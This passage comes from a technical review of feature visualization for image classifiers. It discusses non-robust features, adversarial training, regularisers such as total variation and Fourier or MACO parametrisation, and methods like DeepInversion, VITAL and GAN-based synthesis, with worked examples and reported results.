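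They chose the target classes in two ways. One version drew them at random, so the visible object in a picture was almost no help in predicting the label. In the other, every class had a fixed target, so that all dogs might become "cats". A network that learned from the visible objects in the second version would call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than chance. These were the accuracies on ordinary photographs:

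| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains very small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. Restricted ImageNet uses larger photographs in a few broad classes. The new networks could score this well only if the small changes contained information about what the target classes look like in real photographs.

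Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a weakness in the version with random targets, where the changes might also have made visible features, such as overall colour, slightly more typical of the target class. A linear classifier that used only robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on that version, but only 6.81%, below chance, after training on the version with fixed targets. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that matches the result for Restricted ImageNet; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.) The 43.7% for fixed targets is therefore the better evidence, although it is lower.

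### Patterns that affect only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a network can respond to patterns that carry no useful information about the class. He searched for small changes to an image that would make one network choose the target class while ten other networks, trained on the same task, still recognised the original object. The changes worked on the first network 98.6% of the time. On a newly trained network, they produced the target class 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial changes.

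Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The new network got 23.7% of the ordinary photographs right with standard adversarial changes, but only 2.5% with his special changes. With the special changes, it gave the shifted label in 75.9% of cases, which means it had learned from the visible objects and largely ignored the changes. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features.

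Nakkiran also built a case where the fragility came from the training. The task was to tell black squares from white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. But when he trained a network until it fitted even the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer for almost every test image. When he stopped training early, the network was robust.

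*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for changes that don't use features of the data, and treats them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. Activation maximization follows the whole gradient, as an ordinary adversarial attack does, so its images could contain both useful patterns and bugs.

One test is to show a synthesised image to a second, separately trained network. If that network also gives the class a high score, the pattern probably comes from regularities in the data. The test is not conclusive, because two networks with the same strides may both respond strongly to the same grid patterns.

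### Whether non-robust features are useful in general

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that non-robust features help a network trained on labelled photographs, but doubt that this makes the features truly useful. A network would also learn to use a meaningless mark if someone added it to every training picture of a cat.

They tested whether other kinds of training could use the features too. They built one set of images with only robust features and one with only non-robust features, both derived from networks trained with labels. They then trained networks on each set in four ways: using labels, matching altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden parts of a picture, and removing added noise. Finally, they trained a simple linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached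 with ordinary photographs.

For CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four kinds of training was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. This is a reasonable objection to calling them properties of cats or dogs in general, but it matters less for explaining a particular classifier. A classifier that learned from labels can rely on the shortcuts even if another network would not, and an accurate account of it has to include them.

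### Networks trained to resist small changes

If some of the noise reflects non-robust features, a network that doesn't use them should produce cleaner images. Adversarial training makes such networks. For each training image *x* with label *y*, the computer first finds the small change δ that increases the network's error *L* most. It then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the error on the changed image:

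$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues trained two 50-layer ResNets of the same type, one with adversarial training and one without. They then searched for images that maximise single units in the layer before the output, starting from both photographs and random noise and using no regulariser. The standard network's images tended to look meaningless or resemble the starting image, while the robust network's showed easily recognisable features. Each unit in the robust network gave the same kind of feature from different starting images. The same features also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most, so they were not simply artefacts of the search.

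Both networks had the same type of architecture, and the search was the same, so strides, pooling and gradient steps cannot account for all of the noise. At least part of it must depend on the learned weights. Strides may still contribute, because some weights balance the uneven gradient, as in the row of seven pixels, and adversarial training might favour those weights.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same idea to generate pictures of whole classes, and many of the pictures look realistic. But they drew each starting image from a normal distribution fitted to the photographs of its class, so it already had some of the class's typical colours and layout. The results of Engstrom and colleagues from random noise suggest that this starting point was not the only reason the images were recognisable.

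Even these pictures seem to contain more than a viewer can see. Santurkar and colleagues evaluated them with the Inception Score, which is high when the pictures are varied and a separate classifier is confident about what each one shows. Their ImageNet pictures scored 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The pictures did much worse on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to make other networks confident too.

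A recognisable image can also reveal an undesirable feature. When Santurkar and colleagues tried to turn horses into zebras with one robust classifier, they found that a network may rely on the background instead of the animal. They suggest richer training data as a remedy.

### Why a robust network is a different network

Robust and standard networks learn different features, so a clean image from a robust network does not show that the noise from a standard network was meaningless. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to choose which features a network learns. The robust ImageNet classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used to make their pictures was only 45% accurate.

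The coarse and fine patterns make the objection concrete. Ilyas and colleagues worked out what adversarial training does to a classifier for two normally distributed classes. It still learns the true class averages, but it behaves as if each variance σ² were larger. When the patterns vary independently, the new variance is

$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

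where 1/λ grows with the size of the changes that the classifier must resist. Take 1/λ = 1 as an illustration. (The formula holds only up to a certain size of change.) The variances 4 and 0.01 become about 5.83 and 1.11, which gives these two classifiers for the same data:

| | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the coarse pattern | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Weight of the fine pattern | 20 | 0.18 |
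| Fine pattern's share of the best picture | 99.9% | 22% |
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 87% | 70% |

The robust classifier's picture looks much more like the visible difference between the classes, but it explains a less accurate classifier. The stripes correctly described the standard classifier. Ilyas and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for deep networks, arguing that no explanation of a network can be both meaningful to people and faithful as long as the network relies on non-robust features.

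The same calculation gives one reason why the gradients of robust networks look more natural. In this example, the angle between the gradient and the difference between the class averages is 83 degrees for the standard classifier and 22 degrees for the robust one. Ilyas and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind, but only for classifiers with a linear boundary. *MAGIC* (2022) mentions a conjecture that adversarial training keeps the gradients of deep networks closer to the small region of pixel space that natural images occupy. If so, a search that follows these gradients would be less likely to produce noise.

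One way to answer the objection is to use the robust network for the actual task, so that people examine the same network they rely on. However, this reduces accuracy. *MAGIC* uses a classifier trained to resist only very small changes, and reports that it remains highly accurate and is still suitable for synthesising images.

The robustness of these networks is also in dispute. Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary training on images with only robust features produces a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues tested this with stronger attacks and with training methods that don't use labels, and found that little of the robustness remained.

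### Training on photographs without backgrounds

In *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations* (2023), Nielsen, Grundeland and colleagues changed the training photographs instead of the training method. They suspected that standard networks give unclear images partly because the networks learn from backgrounds. Using photographs in which people had already outlined every object, the researchers trained four networks of the same design and synthesised images for each with the same simple penalty on pixel values.

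| Training photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.81% |
| Black background | 83.55% |
| Random noise as background | 78.95% |
| Half black background, half unaltered | 88.84% |

The images from the standard network were mostly noise. Those from the network trained with black backgrounds showed a cat's ears and eyes, or green leaves in an orange pot. Nielsen and colleagues judged this by eye, without measuring clarity or using independent viewers. All three altered training sets made the network less accurate on ordinary photographs. The improvement in accuracy they report applies only to the training photographs.

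The clearer images may accurately represent the networks that produced them, but they don't show what the standard network had learned about cats. The standard network's higher accuracy may depend partly on backgrounds that were missing from the other networks' training images.

Some images from the network trained with noisy backgrounds, such as those for "TV monitor", consisted only of fine noise. Nielsen and colleagues compare this to the noise they had put into the training pictures, but they did not test whether the network had come to associate that noise with the class. If it had, the speckle would accurately show a flaw in the training data, much like the wrong colours in images from the classifier whose colour channels were in the wrong order.

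### Different pictures with the same activations

The noise described so far comes from maximising an activation, but noise can also appear when an image is synthesised to reproduce the activations of a real photograph. Researchers call the synthesised image a model metamer if it produces nearly the same activations as the photograph but looks completely different to people. The name comes from colour vision, where metamers are mixtures of light that differ physically but look identical.

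Engstrom and colleagues found that these pairs are easy to make for a standard network. They took two photographs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and searched for a change δ to the first that would give it the activations of the second:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|$$

Here *R* is the list of activations in the layer before the output. The search succeeded, but the result still looked almost exactly like *x*₁. If *x*₁ shows a dog and *x*₂ a boat, the altered dog picture produces nearly the same activations in this layer as the boat picture. The plainly visible dog has almost no influence on these activations, which depend heavily on a faint change that a viewer would overlook.

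With a robust network, the same search produced images that resembled *x*₂, though not in every detail, even when the photographs came from classes absent from the training data. When Engstrom and colleagues required the image to stay close to *x*₁, the standard network's activations still came close to those of *x*₂. The robust network's activations did so only when the researchers allowed changes much larger than those it was trained to resist. So its behaviour was not merely a direct effect of training on small changes.

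Ilyas and colleagues had used the same kind of search to make a whole training set. For each training photograph, they altered an unrelated photograph to match its activations in a standard network, then gave the result the training photograph's label. The results tended to look like the unrelated starting photographs, but a new network trained on them classified ordinary photographs well, even when it had a different architecture. Other networks can therefore learn to recognise real boats from at least some of the faint patterns that a standard network treats as a boat.

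## Hand-built constraints: what they remove and what they add

*Feature Visualization* ranks the constraints researchers add to the search from weakest to strongest, starting with none and ending with choosing photographs from a dataset. Hand-built constraints fall between these extremes and are weaker than a separately trained generator.

The linear classifier with weights of 0.5 for the coarse pattern and 20 for the fine pattern is a good test case, because we know the fine pattern makes up 99.94% of its best picture's squared norm. A constraint that hides the fine pattern therefore misrepresents this classifier.

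### Penalties on pixel values and on differences between neighbours

The penalty λ‖*x*‖² that Simonyan and colleagues used limits extreme pixel values, but it can also make a feature that depends on strong contrast, such as black stripes on white, look paler than the pattern the unit responds to most. Against speckle, many researchers add a penalty on the differences between neighbouring pixels, called total variation. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used the form

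$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j}\left[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right]^{\beta/2}$$

where β sets how heavily large differences count. For a single row of eight pixels with values between 0 and 1, the penalty is the sum of the differences, each raised to the power β:

| Row of pixels | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Sharp edge: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
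| Even ramp from 0 to 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 0.14 |

Stripes get the largest penalty in every column, so penalising total variation reduces fine noise. But when β is 2, the penalty for a sharp edge is seven times that for a ramp, so outlines blur. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that values of β below 1 often match the statistics of photographs better. However, these values worsened another artefact, in which brightness changes collect at isolated points or along curves, so they chose a value above 1 and accepted some loss of sharpness.

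A total variation penalty favours flat patches of colour, so a smooth-looking animal in a synthesised image is weak evidence that the network ignores fur. Nguyen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this penalty alone gave fairly good images. For each step that raised the activation, their method took 100 steps to reduce total variation. *SALVE* (2025) still uses the penalty, along with a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations of the image.

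### Blurring the image at every step

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune blurred the image slightly after every gradient step. They also shrank all pixel values a little each time and set the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero. Setting pixels to zero could remove faint texture along with faint speckle.

A small worked example shows how strongly repeated blurring acts. Suppose the blur replaces each pixel in a row with 80% of its own value plus 10% of each neighbour's. Stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next keep 60% of their strength, while a wave that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 98.5%. If the gradient adds ε*g* to a pattern at every step and the blur then leaves a fraction *m* of the total, the pattern's strength *z* settles where the two effects balance:

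$$z = m\,(z + \epsilon g) \quad\Rightarrow\quad z = \frac{m}{1-m}\,\epsilon g$$

The factor *m*/(1 − *m*) is 1.5 for the stripes and about 65 for the wave. If these are the fine and coarse patterns of the linear classifier, their strengths settle at 1.5 × 20 = 30 and 65 × 0.5 ≈ 32, in units of ε. The fine pattern's share of the squared norm falls from 99.94% to 46%, or to 9% if each neighbour contributes 20% instead of 10%. The classifier does not change in either case and still depends mostly on the fine pattern.

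*Feature Visualization* describes blurring as equivalent to penalising the squared strength of each frequency, with a larger penalty for higher frequencies. It warns that this discourages real edges as well as noise. A bilateral filter, which blurs while preserving edges, is a slight improvement, but it would still remove a faint texture that the network uses.

### Random shifts, scaling and rotation

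Another approach is to require that the image still activates the unit after small random changes. The search then maximises an average over transformations τ:

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[a(\tau(x))\right]$$

This works well against grid patterns. With a stride of 2, the gradient in the earlier example alternated between 1 and 2 along a row of pixels. If the image shifts by one pixel half the time, the average gradient is 1.5 at every pixel, so it has no stripes. Rotation disrupts other fine patterns. Turning a 224-pixel image by 5 degrees moves a pixel at the middle of an edge by about 10 pixels, which scrambles fine stripes but hardly changes the outline of a dog.

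For most of their images, Olah and colleagues shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used a later implementation of the same method with its default rotations, scalings and crops.

A classifier processes each photograph in one orientation, so it may use a fine pattern that a rotation would disrupt. Averaging over rotations removes such patterns from the synthesised image, even though they affect real classifications. The averaging also weakens the image synthesised for a unit that responds only to lines at one exact angle.

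The transformations can leave artefacts of their own. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) tested each one separately and found that rotating, shifting and resizing all left marks at the edges of the image. Random crops produced a strongly zoomed, smoother picture. To avoid edge marks, Olah and colleagues added a 16-pixel border before transforming the image and cropped it off afterwards.

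### Changing the direction of the search

The constraints so far change the objective, so a different image becomes the best one. Fourier parametrisation changes only the direction in which the search moves. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a Fourier coefficient records each wave's strength and position. The search adjusts these coefficients *z* instead of the pixels:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

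Here 𝓕⁻¹ adds the waves into an image, and the scaling factors *w* are larger for low frequencies. The same change in *z* therefore changes a coarse wave more than a fine one. Because the gradient with respect to *z* also contains *w*, each step changes a wave in the image in proportion to *w*². A coarse wave with ten times the scaling factor of a fine one changes 100 times as much per step. But *z* can still produce every image, and each image has the same activation as before.

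Suppose the search on the linear classifier starts from an image of zeros and has a penalty on the squared norm, so that each pattern has a best strength. At each step, an ordinary search moves both patterns 0.1% of the remaining distance to their best strengths. The scaled search moves the coarse pattern 10% of the remaining distance and the fine one still 0.1%.

| Steps | Fine pattern's share, ordinary search | Fine pattern's share, scaled search |
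|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.94% | 27% |
| 50 | 99.94% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 99.94% | 99.94% |

Both searches end at the same image, but after ten steps the scaled one has produced mostly the coarse pattern. Blurring keeps the fine pattern's share low however long the search runs.

A deep network has many images from which no small step raises the activation further, and the direction of the search affects which one it reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their scaling only speeds up the search or also leads it to a different kind of image. Their searches kept improving with many more steps, which suggests they had not finished. But the scaling seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even without any other constraint.

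Colours need separate treatment because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and searched in a transformed colour space that removes them. If all three channels have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, brightness then changes 28 times as fast as the balance between red and green for the same gradient. This suppresses rainbow tints, but it could also delay a real colour feature, such as the contrast between a red fruit and green leaves.

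Researchers still use the Fourier search. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) combines it with the colour correction, and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies it to a network for microscope images of neurons.

### Fixing the strength of every frequency

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues found that the Fourier search no longer kept fine noise out of images for newer networks. They synthesised images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and compared their frequency strengths with those of photographs. The synthesised images had far more energy at high frequencies. The team did not see this excess with older networks.

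Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of each frequency, called its magnitude, at the average over natural images. The search can change only the phase, which determines where the peaks and troughs of each wave fall:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(r\,e^{i\varphi}\right), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\mathcal{F}(x')|\,\right] \text{ over natural images } x'$$

MACO's search adjusts the phase φ and keeps the magnitudes *r* fixed. This choice is based on experiments which found that people recognise objects mainly from phase. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the image's norm, so MACO needs no penalty on the size of pixel values. It uses two random transformations. One adds noise, and the other enlarges a crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average.

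This hard constraint can hide what a classifier relies on, as the linear classifier shows. With zero set halfway between the classes, MACO would fix the fine pattern's share of the squared norm at about 0.4%, its share in an average real picture, no matter how large the classifier's weight for it. The search could change only which way round the stripes go. The stripes would appear at a realistic strength, but a viewer would probably miss them, even though they are the stronger of the classifier's two clues.

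*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO on the grounds that it keeps the image within the distribution of natural images. That claim is too strong, because combining natural magnitudes with random phases produces a cloudy texture rather than a photograph.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier search on 500 images for each of three networks. They measured the distance from each synthesised image to the nearest photograph of its class, using the network's activations, and ran the images through six other classifiers.

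| Network | Distance, MACO | Distance, Fourier | Recognised by others, MACO | Recognised by others, Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1473 | 1815 | 64–96% | 25–61% |
| ViT | 1097 | 1817 | 48–84% | 25–62% |
| ResNet50V2 | 1248 | 1837 | 82–97% | 20–64% |

Other networks recognise MACO's images better, but the improvement was smaller on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of synthesised and real images, and lower is better. For ResNet50V2, it fell only from 318 to 313.

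Removing MACO's components one after another showed how much activation is lost in making the images realistic. The average logit for FlexiViT was 5.1 with the full method and 11.7 without its transformations (random crops and noise). The Fourier search reached 12.4 without its transformations and 3.2 with them. Most of the lost activation therefore comes from the transformations, and fixing the magnitudes reduces activation only slightly. But without transformations the two methods also had similar FID scores, so the fixed magnitudes alone don't account for MACO's advantage.

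In a study with 174 participants, Fel and colleagues tested whether synthesised images help people predict a network's behaviour. In each trial, participants saw the same photograph twice, with a square covering a different part each time, and chose the version they thought a class unit would respond to more. Seeing MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with seeing no synthesised images, or by about 2 when a mask made unimportant areas of the MACO images transparent. Images from the Fourier search did not significantly improve the odds.

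All the units in this study stood for whole classes, such as "llama" or "broccoli". A participant who recognised a llama in the synthesised image could choose the photograph in which the llama was less covered. The result is good evidence that people recognise the classes better in MACO images, but little evidence about whether details such as texture or background are faithful. Fel and colleagues themselves warn that an image may have to depart from natural magnitudes to be informative, including when it exposes a misleading feature.

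### Matching the statistics stored in the network

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, took their constraint from the network itself. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel and store its mean and variance over the training data. Their method, DeepInversion, searches for images that the network assigns to a class and that also reproduce these stored values. To the usual penalties on pixel size and total variation it adds

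$$R_{\text{feature}} = \sum_l \|\mu_l(\hat{x}) - \mu_l^{\text{stored}}\| + \sum_l \|\sigma_l^2(\hat{x}) - \sigma_l^{2,\,\text{stored}}\|$$

where μ and σ² are the channel means and variances in layer *l*, computed over a batch of synthesised images. Noise that drives a channel far beyond its usual level now carries a penalty. The term can also weaken a real feature if it activates a channel unusually strongly.

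Yin and colleagues wanted to train new networks without the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, a new network trained only on images made with pixel penalties reached 30.0% accuracy, compared with 91.4% when the images also matched the stored statistics. For ImageNet, they made images with a 50-layer ResNet and tested them on four other networks. Those networks correctly classified 6.7% to 28.0% of the images made with pixel penalties alone and 80.1% to 94.4% of the DeepInversion images.

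The pictures still had simplified backgrounds, with plain green for grass and plain blue for the sea. Yin and colleagues suggest that the classifier may retain only what it needs to identify the object, or that the images may look alike because every search started from the same kind of random noise. They also found that the style changed with the settings of the search, so a plain green background is poor evidence about how the classifier treats grass.

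The stored values are averages over all classes, so a single picture need not match them. A picture of a dog, for example, should activate a fur channel more than the average photograph does. A batch of varied pictures can match the averages more easily, which may explain a result that Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report in *VITAL*. They used CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, to check whether DeepInversion images were recognisable. CLIP identified the class of 29.9% of images made in batches of 64, but only 4.7% of images made one at a time.

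### Imitating the activations of real photographs

VITAL, the method that Görgün and colleagues propose, searches for an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximising an activation. The references for a class are 50 random training photographs, and those for an inner unit are the pieces of photographs that activate it most.

For each channel, the computer sorts the activations at all positions from lowest to highest, in the synthesised image and in each reference. It averages the sorted lists of the references and compares the result with the synthesised image:

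$$L = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(z_{(i)} - \bar{r}_{(i)}\right)^2$$

Here *D* is the number of positions, *z*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th lowest activation in the synthesised image, and *r̄*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th lowest activation averaged over the references. The search minimises this difference for all channels of several layers.

The "ladybird" channel from the earlier example shows why this reduces repetition. If the reference photographs show one ladybird each, 4 of the 49 positions have an activation of 10 and the rest have 0. An image full of ladybirds has 45 wrong values, so its loss is 45 × 100 / 49 ≈ 92. One ladybird of the right size gives a loss of zero wherever it is, because sorting discards the positions.

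Discarding the positions can also jumble an object's parts. Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic structure in images for "Persian cat" and poor results for complicated objects such as an ambulance. When they matched single blocks of layers, the early blocks gave mostly colour and texture, while later ones gave more shape but also more high-frequency noise.

Photographs that activate a beak detector may also contain grass. For inner units, Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score before sorting. The score comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a unit and estimates how much each earlier activation contributed to it. If the estimates are right, activations caused by the grass should receive little weight.

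They compared the methods on a 50-layer ResNet. Own-network accuracy is the share of synthesised images that this ResNet assigns to the intended class:

| Images | Own-network accuracy | Recognised by CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier search | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

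The low accuracy for MACO is surprising, because Fel and colleagues reported that other networks recognised 82% to 97% of their ResNet images. The two groups used different ResNet versions and image sizes. The random crops may also contribute, since the search raises the logit for enlarged pieces of the image rather than for the whole image that the network later classifies.

MACO also did poorly on inner units. For each of 90 units, Görgün and colleagues compared MACO's images with the 50 photographs that activated the unit most. When a synthesised image and one of these photographs are picked at random, the MACO image activates the unit more in only 26% of cases, compared with 56% for VITAL. An unconstrained search can produce images that activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so constraints can greatly reduce activation.

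In a study of how understandable the images were, 58 people rated how well images fitted a given class name. VITAL received about ten times as many high ratings as the other methods. The difference was similar when participants compared images for inner units with photographs that activated those units. They also described some class images without a hint, and a language model measured how close each description was to the true class name. The median similarity for VITAL was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods.

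The comparison for inner units favours VITAL because participants judged how well each image matched pieces of photographs that strongly activate the unit, and VITAL used the same kind of pieces as references. The free descriptions are better evidence, but they measure only whether people recognise the class, not whether the network uses what they see.

A second study, with 42 people, used the task with partly covered photographs. For inner units, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier search. These differences are much smaller than those in the ratings, and the study covered only nine inner units. Görgün and colleagues do not report a control group that saw no synthesised images. Such a group matters because people without any such images were right 83% of the time in a pilot by Fel and colleagues, in which the squares covering parts of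 the photographs often hid only background.

### How much of VITAL's gain comes from the references

The FID in the comparison uses activations from a late layer of the same ResNet in which VITAL adjusts its images to match the activations of real images. Görgün and colleagues concede that the score is "aligned with our objective". CLIP provides a more independent measure of whether an image is recognisable. But the reference photographs contain class information, and the network may not use all of it.

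Görgün and colleagues normally leave out the relevance scores when they make class images, and nothing in the search refers to the class's logit. Two ResNets could be identical except for the final weights, which turn the last hidden layer's activations into logits, so that one identifies sheep by their wool and the other by the grass around them. The reference photographs and the matched layers would be the same for both, so VITAL would produce the same picture of a woolly animal on grass. That picture could be convincing for both networks without showing how they differ.

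High own-network accuracy does not rule this out, because each network would classify the picture correctly from its own evidence, whatever else the picture contained.

Görgün and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how much recognisability depends on the references. They added photographs from outside the class to the reference set:

| Photographs from outside the class | Own-network accuracy | Recognised by CLIP |
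|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

Every row used the same network, which still recognised nearly all of the images while CLIP recognised fewer and fewer. CLIP's score therefore cannot measure only what the network has learned about the class. The experiment does not prove that images from clean references are wrong, because contaminated references could also make the images less accurate.

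When Görgün and colleagues added relevance scores to the class image for the mushroom "agaric", only the cap and the colour of its spores remained. They describe a trade-off between how easily people can understand an image and how faithful it is to the network's reasoning. Their main comparison used class images without relevance scores, which they consider easier to understand.

### Adjusting the method until people recognise the result

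The research project Explainable Intelligent Systems raises a more general objection in an essay. The computer adjusts the image to raise an activation, but researchers also adjust the method, and they keep the changes that make the images easier to understand. The images are then readable partly because of this selection, so they don't show that the network's units are themselves readable.

The essay compares this with a statistician who tries one analysis after another until a result is significant. Such exploration can suggest good hypotheses, but testing them requires settings chosen in advance. The essay also objects to the assumption that high-frequency patterns are irrelevant to real classifications, citing Ilyas and colleagues' work on non-robust features.

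Total variation, random rotations and MACO's average magnitudes contain no information about ostriches. If a search that starts from noise produces an ostrich's head, the information about its shape must come from the network. These constraints still distort which features appear, since they can leave out a fine pattern that matters more to the network than the head. VITAL's references do contain ostriches, so VITAL can also add parts that the class unit does not use.

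*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) synthesises images for single channels of a diffusion model and for features found by a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. It uses the same kinds of constraints for both and attributes any difference in readability to the autoencoder. The shared constraints make this comparison more informative than a gallery of images from one method, but the attribution assumes that they suit both targets equally well. If single channels respond more to fine texture, a penalty on total variation will remove more of what they respond to, and the channels will look less meaningful than they are.

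## Images from GANs and diffusion models: what the generator contributes

Hand-built constraints rule out some unnatural images, but a cloudy texture can still satisfy most of them. A generator trained on photographs is a much stronger constraint, because the search can only return images that the generator can produce. This removes most of the speckle, but fur, grass or a sharp outline in the result may come from the generator instead of the unit.

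### Searching over a generator's input

A generator turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator trains against a second network that learns to tell the generator's images from real photographs.

For *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, the researchers used generators that two of them, Dosovitskiy and Brox, had already trained in a similar way to rebuild photographs from the activations of one layer of CaffeNet, an early classifier with eight layers. Each rebuilt image had to be close to the original photograph, produce similar activations and pass for real. To explain a unit, the researchers left both the classifier and the generator *G* unchanged and searched for the code

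$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left[\, a(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\| \,\right]$$

where *a* is the unit's activation and λ is a small penalty weight of 0.005. The gradient passes back through the classifier to the pixels, then through the generator to the code:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial y} = J^{\top}\, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

The matrix *J* records how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. Using *J* to convert the pixel gradient into a gradient for the code filters the noise, because any fine stripes in the pixel gradient that no small change in the code could produce have no effect on the search.

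The researchers also kept every number in the code within the range that real photographs usually produce. This made the images much better, presumably because the generator produces poor images from codes unlike those it was trained on.

Codes from CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced images made of highly repeated fragments, while codes from the sixth layer, which combines information from the whole picture, produced coherent objects. The researchers suggest that each number in a convolutional code controls only a small area, so the search has to adjust the areas separately and nothing determines how many robins the picture should contain. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the extra repetition came from the synthesis.

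The generator worked best for CaffeNet, the network whose activations it learned to decode. The images were worse for GoogLeNet and worse again for a 50-layer ResNet, although both are more accurate classifiers. The researchers think either that the generator suits networks similar to CaffeNet or that gradients pass less well through deep networks. Either way, a muddled image from a ResNet is poor evidence that the ResNet has learned less than CaffeNet.

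In *Plug and Play Generative Networks* (2017), several of the same researchers added a learned prior over the codes, and random noise at each step to make the images more varied. They were already moving from searching for one best image towards sampling many.

### Testing the generator on networks with known features

The 2016 team also tested how much the images reflected the unit and how much they reflected the generator. They trained three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes, half containing ordinary photographs and half containing altered ones. To make the altered photographs, they cut pictures into quarters and shuffled the pieces for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the pictures for the third.

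The same generator produced the images for all the classes. Units for ordinary classes often gave coherent, sharp images with realistic colours, while units for altered classes gave cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail. The generator is therefore not the only reason an image shows a whole bird in natural colours.

However, this generator can evidently produce all three alterations, and they are easy to see, unlike the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues showed to be useful to classifiers. A closer test would add faint stripes to the training photographs of some classes and check whether the stripes appear in the synthesised images. If they didn't, clean images from this generator would be no evidence that a classifier ignores such patterns.

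A second experiment looked at odd compositions. The images synthesised for some units showed a school bus at the edge of the picture, or patches of dog fur instead of a dog on four legs. The researchers split each of five such classes in two, moving the photographs with a standard view of the object into a new class. They added modified copies until each of the ten classes had about 1,300 pictures, then trained a network on these and the other ImageNet classes.

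The units for the new classes gave a complete bus with wheels and windows, a terrier standing on its feet and a tabby cat seen from the front. The units for the remaining photographs gave images much like the earlier ones. The generator could therefore draw a whole bus, and the original unit's odd images reflected the photographs it had learned from. Standard views had been rare in those classes:

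| Classes with odd images | Standard views | Classes with clear images | Standard views |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
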